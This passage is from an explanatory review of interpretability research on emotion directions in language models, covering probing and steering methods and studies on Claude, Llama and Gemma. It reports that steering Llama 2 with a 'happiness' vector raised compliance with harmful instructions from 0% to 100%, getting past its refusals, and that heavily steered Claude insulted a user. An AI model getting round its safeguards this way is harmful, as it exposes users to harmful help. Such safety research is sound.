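# Do language models use the same internal direction to recognise an emotion and to express it?

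## How emotions are read from and added to a language model's activations

Large language models write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. They learn to do this from a vast amount of human writing, much of it emotional. Most can tell an angry message from a cheerful one, and most can write in either tone on request. Researchers can find patterns inside a model that correspond to particular emotions and alter them while the model runs. The question is whether a model uses the same pattern to recognise anger and to express it.

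In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared the emotions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented at the end of a user's message with those it represented just before the first word of its reply. In one exchange, an annoyed user complained that the last response was completely unhelpful and a waste of time. The model replied without anger, thanking the user for being direct and conceding the point. Across eight prompts of this kind, emotion readings at the two points correlated only weakly (r = 0.11).

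Emotion is a useful test case because a message and its reply can differ in emotion. An angry message, for example, usually shouldn't get an angry answer. Many other properties of text carry over from message to reply. A question in French normally gets an answer in French, so a pattern that tracked incoming French would look just like one that prepared outgoing French. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that models with no special instructions fall into a professional tone and rarely echo a user's anger or disgust. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, alignment with the speaker's emotion dropped from the input to the reply, even though the model kept attending to the emotional parts of the input while it wrote.

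### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers (32 in a typical mid-sized model). Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total at one token position, called the residual stream, is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block up to a given layer (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. All these internal numbers are called activations. Below, *h* is the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer, and *d* is how many numbers it contains, often 4,096.

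The model processes a chat as one continuous document. The user's turn follows a label such as "Human", and then the word "Assistant" and a colon introduce the reply. This colon, called the Assistant colon, is the last position before the reply, and the model computes the reply's first token from the activations there.

The same layers with the same weights process the user's words and the model's own, which is the best prior reason to expect a shared direction for recognising and expressing an emotion. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) start from this symmetry in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, but they find a difference between writing a text and rating it. They had Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 topics, then recomputed the probability of every token with a different request placed in front. The probabilities moved by 0.010 on average when the new request was a rewording of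 the request for a poem, and by 0.034 when it asked for a rating of the poem. The gap shrank to a factor of about 1.8 with a wider set of wordings, but it appeared in all five models they tried. The experiment didn't examine emotion or directions, but it makes it harder to argue that shared weights are enough to establish a shared direction.

### Finding a direction and reading along it

The usual recipe for an emotion direction is a difference of means. Researchers run angry passages and contrasting passages through the model, average the activations of each set, and subtract:

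v = mean(h | angry) − mean(h | contrast)

Anything both sets share, such as being English prose, cancels out, leaving a direction that points from the average contrasting passage towards the average angry one.

Groups differ on the contrast. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, took 7,417 short texts that carry exactly one of eight emotion labels and subtracted the average of the other seven emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write twelve stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. Both groups then cleaned the result: they worked out the main ways in which activations vary on neutral text and removed those components from the emotion vectors. This sounds like housekeeping, but it can matter a great deal. In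 the smaller of the two Qwen models that Khan and colleagues studied, one component accounted for over 99% of the neutral variation at the layer they used. Cleaning raised the average detection score across layers from 0.616 to 0.883. (The score is the chance that a random text with the emotion ranks above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing.)

A reading direction comes from activations while the model takes in text, and an expression direction comes from activations while it produces emotional text or is about to. The distinction is somewhat blurred for the Claude vectors, because Claude wrote the stories used to extract them. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that extraction from generated text mixes the model's representation of an emotion with its ability to write in that emotion. A small model without instruction training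 can't reliably follow a request for a sad story, so the method fails whether or not the model represents sadness. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses third-person descriptions of emotion for much the same reason, to keep role-play out of the vectors.

With a direction in hand, reading is one line of arithmetic. Scale v to length 1, multiply it with h entry by entry, and add up:

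score = v · h

This is the projection of h onto v, and it serves as a simple probe: the higher the score, the more of the emotion the activation carries along that line. Cosine similarity is the same product with both lengths divided out:

cos(u, h) = (u · h) / (|u| |h|)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles, or orthogonal) to 1 (same direction). For example, if activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, an activation of (3, 4) would have length 5. Its projection onto an "anger" direction of (1, 0) would be 3, and its cosine similarity with that direction would be 0.6.

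A good probe score shows that the model's activations contain information about the emotion, but not that the model uses that information, as Khan and colleagues stress about their own probes.

### Adding a direction

To test for an effect, researchers add the direction back in while the model runs, which is steering:

h′ = h + a · |h| · v

Here v has length 1, |h| is the length (the norm) of the activation, and a is the strength. With a = 0.1, the toy activation (3, 4) moves to (3.5, 4). A negative value of a moves the activation away from the emotion. Later layers process the altered vector like any other.

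The factor |h| scales the push to the length of the activations. Without it, a push of 0.5 might do nothing or might wreck the output, depending on that length. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, left the factor out and had to search for a usable range in each model and setting. They settled on ±100 for text in one model and ±0.5 for images in another. Strengths given as a percentage of the norm are easier to compare across models. Khan and colleagues go up to 5% of each token's own norm, while Sofroniew and colleagues mostly stay within 10% of the layer's average norm when they steer Claude's behaviour. Even relative strengths aren't fully comparable between models, though. Sadeghi and Becker set theirs ten times lower for Gemma, a Google model with very long activations, than for Llama and Qwen.

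Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output, so the effect of steering should be compared with the effect of random directions of the same length. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) made this comparison on Moshi, a model that listens and speaks. An emotion classifier gave the unsteered speech a 0.60 probability of being neutral. Four random directions left that probability between 0.53 and 0.60, while the anger direction lowered it to 0.04. But the speech steered with the anger direction sounded happy more often than angry, so a direction can have a much larger effect than random ones without reliably producing the emotion it is named after.

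### How large a cosine has to be

Suppose a reading direction and an expression direction for anger have a cosine of 0.5. Is that a lot?

This cosine is far larger than chance would produce. If one vector of length 1 is taken as the first axis of a d-dimensional space, its cosine with a random vector of length 1 is the random vector's first entry. The squares of the random vector's d entries sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical entry has a size of about 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. On this basis, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) counts any cosine beyond 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero.

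The standard applies to differences of means but not to raw activations, which all point partly in the same direction. In one of the models that Zeng and colleagues studied, pairs of random text activations had an average cosine of 0.75. Subtracting one mean from another removes this shared component.

This is also a very low bar, because two anger directions could clear it by sharing nothing more than "strong feeling". Kuli built each emotion direction twice, from separate halves of the speakers in a speech collection. The cosine similarity between the two anger directions was 0.65, but between anger and surprise it was 0.60. For happiness, the figures were 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. A cosine of 0.6 between reading anger and expressing anger would therefore be weak evidence of anything specific to anger. It would be more convincing if it were higher than the cosines with neighbouring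 emotions, as it was for sadness in Kuli's data, by a margin of 0.58.

The same figures show why a cosine of 1 is the wrong ceiling. Each direction is estimated from a limited sample, so even two estimates of one underlying direction will differ. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about directions from patient data and instead compares its cosines with split-half agreement, which is the cosine between directions estimated from two halves of the data. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured split-half agreement for pleased versus annoyed messages, keeping all messages on a topic in the same half and averaging over 100 random splits. In English, agreement ranged from 0.737 to 0.870 across four models. In Yoruba,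 it fell as low as 0.101 in a model where a trained classifier still got 62.5% of the messages right, so decent detection doesn't guarantee a stable direction.

Split-half agreement also gives a rough forecast. If two directions have agreements r₁ and r₂ and are really the same underneath, then under standard assumptions about measurement error

expected cosine = √(g(r₁) · g(r₂)), where g(r) = 2r / (1 + r)

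The function g corrects for each half containing only half the data. With an agreement between halves of 0.74 for the reading direction and 0.60 for the expression direction, the cosine between the two directions should be about 0.80 if they differ only by noise. An observed cosine of 0.5 would be well below that.

I would be wrong to treat this forecast as exact, and Said and colleagues don't.

They present it as a reference point, not a strict upper limit or a test. Shared material can push a cosine above it, and all fifteen of their comparisons between original texts and their back-translations exceeded it. A surface feature can also produce high agreement. At one layer the Yoruba direction reproduced itself at 0.943, but it was almost entirely a direction for sentence length. A cosine can just as easily be misleadingly low. Khan and colleagues compared a positive-minus-negative emotion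 direction with a direction from sentiment labels on tweets and got a cosine of 0.076 in their smaller model, which rose to 0.717 after they removed the neutral-text component.

### Three meanings of "the same direction"

Cosine captures only one thing people mean by "the same direction", namely that two vectors point the same way.

Two directions can also be called the same if one can be used in place of the other. A reading direction passes if adding it during generation makes the output express that emotion (the read-then-steer test), and an expression direction passes if it detects the emotion in text the model takes in. Vectors can have similar effects even when they point in quite different directions, as Zeng and colleagues found in three models that produce both text and images. They built happy–sad vectors from sentences and, separately, from pictures. At the middle layers, the cosines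 between the two were 0.47, 0.09 and 0.02 in the three models. Yet in the model with 0.09, the picture vector made text happier or sadder as effectively as the sentence vector did, over the same range of strengths. In the model with 0.02, it had about half the effect. Noise in the estimates doesn't seem to explain cosines this low. The least stable of the picture vectors had a split-half agreement of 0.45 and the sentence vectors at least 0.91, for which the formula above still gives an expected cosine of about 0.77 if the underlying directions were identical. Presumably the later layers can turn quite different changes in activations into similar output. Conversely, the direction that detects a property best is often not the one that steers it best, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness.

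The last meaning is that a direction works at the same layer and the same token position in both roles. Vectors from different layers can be compared because every layer adds to the same residual stream. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 among three steering vectors taken from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. Token position is harder to handle because one vector can pick up different people's emotions at different points in a chat. Sofroniew and colleagues also found nearly orthogonal vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. In the exchange with the annoyed user, an anger vector read at the end of the complaint mostly reflects the user's emotion, while the same vector read at the colon after "Assistant" reflects the emotion of the upcoming reply.

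## Why a direction that detects an emotion may fail to produce it

Fitting a probe uses only activations and labels. It doesn't take into account the later layers, which determine how shifting the activations along the probe's direction changes the output. A direction can therefore detect anger almost perfectly, while shifting activations along it has little effect on how angry a reply is, or even makes the reply calmer.

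### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Angry passages average (1, 1) and calm passages average (−1, −1). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0.1. The first might be a noisy measure of how hostile the passage is, and the second a precise measure of how many exclamation marks it contains.

The difference of means points along (1, 1). The best linear classifier divides each entry of that difference by its noise variance, which gives (1, 10). The cosine between the two is 11 / (√2 · √101), or 0.77. If the noise is bell-shaped, the classifier gets about 1 passage in 2,200 wrong, while classifying by projection onto the difference of means gets about 1 in 35 wrong. Nearly all of the classifier's advantage comes from the exclamation marks, since counting those alone would give an error rate of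 about 1 in 1,300.

Suppose that later layers set the anger of the output by multiplying each of the two numbers by a new weight and adding the results. The table shows how much the output anger changes for a step of length 1 along each direction.

| Weights in the later layers | Step along the difference of means | Step along the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +0.71 | +0.10 |
| (1, −0.5) | +0.35 | −0.40 |
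| (1, −2) | −0.71 | −1.89 |

With weights (1, 0), later layers ignore the exclamation marks, and steering along the classifier direction has about a seventh of the effect of steering along the difference of means. With weights (1, −0.5), exclamation marks count slightly against an angry reply, so steering along the classifier direction makes an angry reply less likely, even though that direction is the better detector.

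The difference of means is safer, but the last row shows that it can fail too. If later layers are linear, moving an activation from the calm average to the angry average changes the output by exactly the gap between the model's outputs after an average angry passage and an average calm one. With weights of (1, −2), the output score is −1 after the average angry passage and +1 after the average calm one. The difference of means fails here because the model already responds to anger with calm, and steering reproduces that response.

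### Classifier weights and mean shifts

The gap between (1, 10) and (1, 1) is an example of an old problem in brain imaging. Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a classifier's weights are a filter for extracting a signal and don't show where the signal is. A classifier can give a large weight to a sensor that records only noise, because subtracting that noise cleans up the other sensors. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data removes the effect of this noise correction from the weights. For the best linear classifier between two groups with the same covariance, the result is the difference between the groups' means.

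In language models, Li and colleagues (2023) and Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that the difference of means can steer better than a trained probe. Sadeghi and Becker went further and tested the directions in between:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the two class means, Σ is the covariance of the noise within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is near 0, the formula corrects fully for noise, and as λ grows, w turns towards the difference of means. In the toy example, λ = 0 gives (1, 10), λ = 0.55 gives about (1, 2.4), and a very large λ gives (1, 1). The value 0.55 is the average noise variance, which Sadeghi and Becker call τ. They compared all directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences, so that no direction could do better merely because it was applied more strongly.

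In all three models, detection was best near λ = τ, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best at much larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

For sentiment, the closest of their concepts to emotion, the direction at τ reached 22–54% of the effect when Sadeghi and Becker built the directions from the same prompts that they steered. Their first result was higher, at 76–100%, but there they had built the directions from the first 120 words of Yelp reviews and steered after the first 24 words plus the phrase "Overall, the experience was". So the choice of text can matter about as much as the choice of formula, and a reading direction and an expression direction may differ partly because they come from different kinds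 of text.

Even when a classifier and a difference of means find similar directions, a third direction may have a much larger effect on the model's output. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a cosine of 0.99 between the two in the first layer of GPT-2 small. In another model, Pythia-1.4b, they paired film-review phrases of opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the activation that lay along a given direction. Swapping along the difference of means reversed the model's sentiment judgement in 17.4% of cases, and swapping along the classifier's direction reversed it in 16.8%. A direction trained specifically to change the answer reversed it in 53.5% of cases, and a random direction in 0.6%. Because the cosine and the reversal rates come from different models, they can't be combined into a single result.

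### The causal inner product

The cosine of 0.77 in the toy example depends on the units of the two axes. If we stretch the second axis by √10, the noise becomes the same on both axes and the difference of means becomes (1, 3.2). To give each passage the same score as before, the classifier's second weight has to shrink by √10, so its weights also become (1, 3.2) and the cosine rises to 1.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A steering vector is a displacement and a probe is a rule for turning activations into scores, so they transform differently when the coordinates change. No fixed rule for converting probes into steering vectors holds under every change of coordinates. The conversion requires choosing an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

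Choosing units that equalise the noise makes the classifier agree with the difference of means, but that choice doesn't reflect what later layers do. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) instead chose an inner product based on the model's output. Their account covers the model's last step, where each word y in the vocabulary has a vector u(y) and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(h · u(y)).

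Take a concept that shows up in pairs of words, such as king/queen and man/woman. Suppose the differences u(queen) − u(king) and u(woman) − u(man) all point the same way, along a direction m. Then the log-odds of "queen" over "king" rise in proportion to h · m, so m measures the concept. The intervening direction s comes from contexts. It is the change in h between two contexts that differ in this concept and nothing else, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding s raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves alone every concept that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. In symbols:

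s · m > 0, and s · m′ = 0 for the measuring direction m′ of every causally separable concept

For example, suppose a model measures anger along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1). The direction that changes anger without changing formality must be at right angles to (1, 1), so it is (1, −1), and its cosine with the direction that measures anger is 0.71. Adding (1, 0) instead would make the output both angrier and more formal.

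A causal inner product is one under which the measuring directions of causally separable concepts are always at right angles. Under such an inner product, m and s become the same direction. In ordinary coordinates, the version that Park and colleagues use gives

s = C⁻¹ m

where C is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary.

Park and colleagues' approach requires several assumptions. Each concept must have two values, and a word must reveal which one applies. Word pairs that differ only in that concept must share a direction. There must be as many mutually separable concepts as the activations have dimensions, and separable concepts must be uncorrelated for a word picked at random from the vocabulary. Many inner products still meet these conditions, and Park and colleagues pick the simplest without a principle that singles it out.

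They tested the account on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, including verb forms, capital letters, gender and pairs of languages, but no emotions. After "Long live the", adding the gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word, while in similar prompts it did not change the odds of "King" over "king". The directions for separable concepts were also nearly at right angles. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where the theory predicts it shouldn't.

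For emotion, the main limitation is that the account covers only the choice of the next word at the final layer. An angry reply and a calm one can both begin with "I", and researchers usually steer at middle layers. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that adding a probe's weights to an activation is a type mismatch. They propose a final-layer update that instead shifts the model's average predicted word vector. In their experiments, this changed the target concept with less spillover into unrelated words. Ordinary addition often caused little spillover when the vector was a difference of means, which fits the steering results for truthfulness. They leave intermediate layers to future work.

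### Detectors that steer backwards

The case in the last row of the toy table also occurs in real models. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They tested three models on five concepts (corrigibility, or accepting correction; wealth-seeking; myopia, or favouring the short term; refusal; and truthfulness). For each head, they took the difference of means between texts with and without a concept. They kept the heads whose directions detected the concept well (a score of at least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness) and steered them one at a time at more than 40 strengths. They found heads where adding the direction reliably weakened the concept in all 15 model–concept pairs. One direction for wealth-seeking in a Qwen model had a detection score of 0.97, but the answers became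 less wealth-seeking as they added more of it.

On average, these inverted steering vectors have the opposite of the intended effect, whereas some earlier work had reported this on a minority of inputs. Torop and colleagues selected the three strongest inverted vectors in each pair, so their results show that such vectors exist across models and concepts, but not how common they are.

The same paper also gives a way to detect an inverted vector without generating any text. The test steers one head and measures how the concept scores of later heads change at the end of the question, before the answer begins. The representation response is the slope of these changes over a range of steering strengths, after dividing by the normal spread of the scores. If the later heads' scores fall as the steering gets stronger, the average response is negative and the vector is probably inverted. A cut-off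 at zero classified 81% of 90 vectors correctly.

This matters for inference-time intervention, a popular method that picks the heads that best detect a concept and pushes them all with the same sign. Flipping the sign for heads with a negative response improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. Gemma's truthfulness score was 0.71 without steering. With the standard method, steering to raise the score left it at 0.71, and steering to lower it increased it to 0.75. With the flipped signs, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65, respectively.

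Torop and colleagues present the representation response as a diagnostic and do not identify the cause. One possible cause is that each attention head is only one of many contributors to the residual stream, so a model could express a concept overall even if later layers respond to one head's signal with the opposite sign.

Whole-layer directions can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. The difference-of-means direction separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But when they added it to make the model refuse to answer, the model refused less often and made up more answers. The direction was nearly orthogonal to one that does produce refusals (cosine −0.06).

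Galeone and colleagues found that such a cosine does not predict whether a detector will steer the model. They built a second detector from the model's output vocabulary, and it also separated real from invented places almost perfectly, but its cosine with the first was only 0.11. There is therefore no single "detection direction" to compare with. For a behaviour they could control, wrapping data in code formatting, one vector both detected the behaviour and switched it off, while a direction built from activations for the same behaviour was nearly at right angles to that vector. A low cosine between a reading direction and an expression direction for anger would therefore not rule out a different reading direction that could both detect anger and produce it.

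*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) comes closer to comparing reading with expression. It covers both probes that detect whether a text involves a particular value and directions built while Llama-3.1-8B writes text emphasising that value. The probes detected values reasonably well (an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect), and the directions built during writing steered the model, but the cosine similarities between the two sets were no larger than chance. The probes are classifiers and the writing directions are mean shifts, so the low similarity could come from the different formulas rather than from a difference between reading and writing.

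### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied the question without choosing concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has a direction, and multiplying that direction by the model's output weights identifies the 20 tokens the feature promotes most.

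A feature gets a high input score if those 20 tokens also activate it. It gets a high output score if amplifying it makes them more likely to follow "In my experience," a neutral opening. One feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strengths and produced strings of "school school school" at high ones. A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it led the model to write coherent sentences about someone's hair.

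Among 6,800 randomly sampled features in two Gemma-2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones, which bears on which layers are best for reading emotion and which for steering it. Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled how often steered text contained the intended tokens. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, this filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered results with AxBench's published results for sparse autoencoders, which were lower than the unfiltered results they obtained themselves.

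Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the output score to help pick features and got close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a method that retrains a small set of weights. They also note that a sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each feature, an encoder vector that detects the feature in an activation and a decoder vector that adds it back. They use Haufe's argument to explain why only the decoder vector should count as the feature's representation.

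The output score is higher for features that promote particular words. A feature that made a whole reply colder or more impatient, without promoting any fixed set of words, could therefore be good for steering but get a low score.

### Class separation and steering success

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no relationship between how widely separated a behaviour's positive and negative examples were and the average strength of that behaviour in steered text (r = −0.045, R² = 0.002). The study tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using differences of means at layer 15. If detection and steering were closely linked, behaviours with widely separated examples should have been easier to steer.

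This evidence is weaker than the tiny R² makes it seem. With 50 behaviours, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.2, which rules out a strong link but not a modest one. Bas and Novak also describe the separation in two ways, as a gap between average activations and as a gap between the examples' trait scores, and neither measures detection. In the toy example, doubling both the distance between the means and the spread of the noise would double the gap in activations without changing the error rate. Torop and colleagues note that Braun and colleagues (2025) did find a link when they looked at how well directions separate the classes, with steering backfiring on individual inputs mainly when the separation was poor.

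The type of behaviour made more difference. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly above the same model's 87.9 with a written instruction. For imitations of public figures, steering scored 51.4, while the written instruction scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply facts about a public figure such as Marie Curie. Emotional tone seems more like a disposition than a set of facts, so these results are mildly encouraging for steering it.

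### What carries over to emotion

None of these experiments tested directions for particular emotions such as anger or sadness. Torop and colleagues, Galeone and colleagues, and Park, Choe and Veitch had no emotions among their concepts, and Arad and colleagues sampled features at random. The closest matches are positive versus negative sentiment, which Sadeghi and Becker studied, as did Tigges and colleagues, and neuroticism, one of the personality traits that Bas and Novak steered.

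Sentiment may be too easy a test, because a positive review usually stays positive, whereas an angry chat message usually gets a calm reply. By the linear argument above, a difference of means computed from activations between customers' angry messages and the replies could make replies more soothing. The same formula applied to angry scenes in novels, where the next sentence is often angry too, should make the output angrier. Both directions might detect anger equally well. Steering replies with directions learned from emotional text can test this, provided researchers report what kind of text they used and where in it they took the activations.

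## Steering replies with directions learned from emotional text

Researchers have tried the read-then-steer test with directions learned from emotional text, including stories, social media comments and descriptions of events. A classifier or human readers usually score the emotion in the model's output.

These scores are most informative when compared with scores for unsteered output and for output steered with random directions of the same length. Most of the studies below don't test random directions. Some of these compensate indirectly by checking that each emotion's direction raises the score for that emotion more than the scores for other emotions.

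### An early test on Llama 2

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test on LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. GPT-4 wrote more than 1,200 short second-person scenarios, each meant to provoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming it. In the model's later layers, the activations formed separate clusters for the six emotions, with further clusters for mixtures such as happiness and sadness. The researchers then put the scenarios into a prompt template, extracted a reading vector for each emotion, and added it to the model's activations at the layers where it detected emotion well.

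Steering greatly changed the replies. The unsteered model refused a request for instructions for killing someone. One steered reply began "Oh my gosh, I am so thrilled to help you with that!" and another begged the user not to leave. These are only examples, because Zou and colleagues didn't score tone or try random directions for emotion. They did use a random vector as a control when steering Llama to stop reciting famous quotations.

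Compliance with 500 harmful instructions was 0% without steering, 0% with the sadness vector and 100% with the happiness vector. The sadness result suggests that steering with an arbitrary vector isn't enough to make the model comply, but compliance rates don't measure how sad or happy the replies sounded.

Zou and colleagues took the shift in tone as evidence that the model tracks its own emotional responses and draws on them when it writes. But it is unclear from the scenarios whose emotion the vectors represent. A story addressed to "you" might evoke the chatbot's emotion, the user's or some imagined person's, and a vector for any of these could make a reply sound happier.

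### The recipe for story vectors

Researchers have since used Sofroniew and colleagues' method for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a template for work on other models. The method started with a prompt that gave Claude a topic, such as "A neighbor's tree falls on their property", and an emotion, such as "angry". Claude then wrote twelve one-paragraph stories about a character who felt that way, some in the first person and some in the third. Claude could not use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue or thoughts. In one of the angry stories, the narrator looks up a lawyer's number and stabs at the phone hard enough to crack the screen.

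With 171 emotions and 100 topics, this makes 205,200 stories, or 1,200 per emotion. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that they conveyed the intended emotion.

The averaging starts at the 50th token because the emotion should be apparent by then. If m(e) is the average activation over the 1,200 stories for emotion e, the raw vector is

u(e) = m(e) − mean of m over all 171 emotions

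Every topic appears equally often with every emotion, so a topic such as a fallen tree contributes about as much to the average for "calm" as to the average for "angry". The subtraction removes most of that contribution.

The neutral text for the final cleaning step consists of dialogues, also written by Claude, in which a person asks an AI for information or help, with no feelings and no pleasantries on either side. The researchers remove the top principal components of the activations on these dialogues, enough to explain 50% of the variance. With those components as the columns of a matrix U, the final vector is

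v(e) = u(e) − U Uᵀ u(e)

This step mainly smoothed out fluctuations from one token to the next, and the main findings held without it. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

### What the story vectors detect

The vectors also respond to emotion in text that wasn't used to build them. Sofroniew and colleagues searched large collections of documents and chats for the passages with the highest readings on each vector, and those passages illustrated the vector's emotion. They also wrote twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years and the user doesn't know what to do with its things. In another, a coworker was promoted for the user's project. The readings largely matched the intended emotions.

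However, the researchers took these readings at the Assistant colon, where they may reflect the upcoming reply as much as the message. The "loving" vector was elevated for all twelve messages, including the angry and frightened ones, presumably because Claude was about to offer sympathy.

A test with drug doses gives further evidence that the vectors respond to more than emotional words. A user writes that they feel great because they have taken Tylenol and their pain is gone. When the dose changes from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, the "terrified" reading rises, both within the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant". The messages differ by one digit and the user is cheerful in both, so the vector is responding to the danger of the situation, which is a broader kind of recognition than identifying the user's mood.

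### Steering Claude with the story vectors

To check whether the vectors also affect what Claude writes, Sofroniew and colleagues added them to the activations at that layer, at a strength of 0.5 (half the activations' average length). They first asked "How does he feel?" about an unspecified man and began Claude's answer with "He feels". Each vector reliably made its own emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely. With the "angry" vector, Claude described clenched fists and bared teeth.

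This experiment had no random directions as a control, but comparing the vectors for different emotions serves much of the same purpose. If steering merely disturbed the model, we wouldn't expect the "sad" vector to favour "sad" and the "proud" vector to favour "proud". The comparison also rules out the possibility that all the vectors simply make the output more emotional, which a comparison with random directions wouldn't.

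Describing an angry man is different from answering angrily, though. When the question was "How do you feel?" and the answer began with "I feel", the vectors again made the matching words more likely, but the sampled replies reflected the emotion less. With the "angry" vector, Claude wrote that it was "functioning properly" and ready to help. With the "happy" vector, it said it was content and energised. The researchers note that Claude tends to express uncertainty about whether it feels anything.

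The effect was even weaker on the question "What just happened?", which the researchers asked to see whether the vectors would bring in events from the stories. No such events appeared in the replies, and Claude mostly explained that the conversation had just begun and that it had no context. The replies also showed little emotion. The clearest sign of anger was the word "THIS" in capitals.

The tone changed more in another set of samples, where the researchers steered the words describing an activity in the user's request. Asked what it is like to explain science in simple terms, Claude gave an ordinary answer with the "hostile" vector at 0.1. At 0.3 it accused the user of wanting the subject dumbed down, and at 0.5 it called the user a "pathetic little worm" and largely lost track of the question. Both of these higher strengths are well above the 0.1 that the researchers mostly used to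 study Claude's behaviour.

The researchers also tested whether the vectors that best track Claude's preferences are the ones that shift them most. Claude chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and they converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words for an activity raised its score by 212 on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, the correlation between a vector's readings and Claude's unsteered preferences predicted how much the vector shifted those preferences (r = 0.85).

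That is a much closer link between detection and steering than Bas and Novak found across different behaviours. Much of it may come from a single good–bad axis, however, because the pleasantness of an emotion largely predicted how its readings correlated with preference (r = 0.76). The link also concerns preferences between activities rather than tone of voice.

### When another model wrote the stories

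Claude wrote the stories used to derive its own emotion vectors, so the vectors may partly capture how it writes about an emotion. That would make it less surprising if vectors learned from reading text could also steer its replies.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) provides a partial check by applying the same method to six Gemma 2 models, which read 205,200 stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of writing their own. The resulting vectors had a similar arrangement to Claude's. Their main axis accounted for 27–32% of the variation among emotions, compared with about 27% in Claude, and its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.71–0.78, compared with 0.81. So a model doesn't need to have written the stories for this arrangement to appear.

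The arrangement is a weak test, though. Hollowell also built vectors from the Gemma models' input token embeddings alone, without running any layers. These vectors already correlated at 0.48–0.51 with human ratings of pleasantness, so the choice of words in the stories supplies a good part of the pattern. Hollowell didn't steer the models, so the study doesn't show whether vectors from another model's stories change tone as effectively as vectors from a model's own stories.

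### Word lists and descriptions of events

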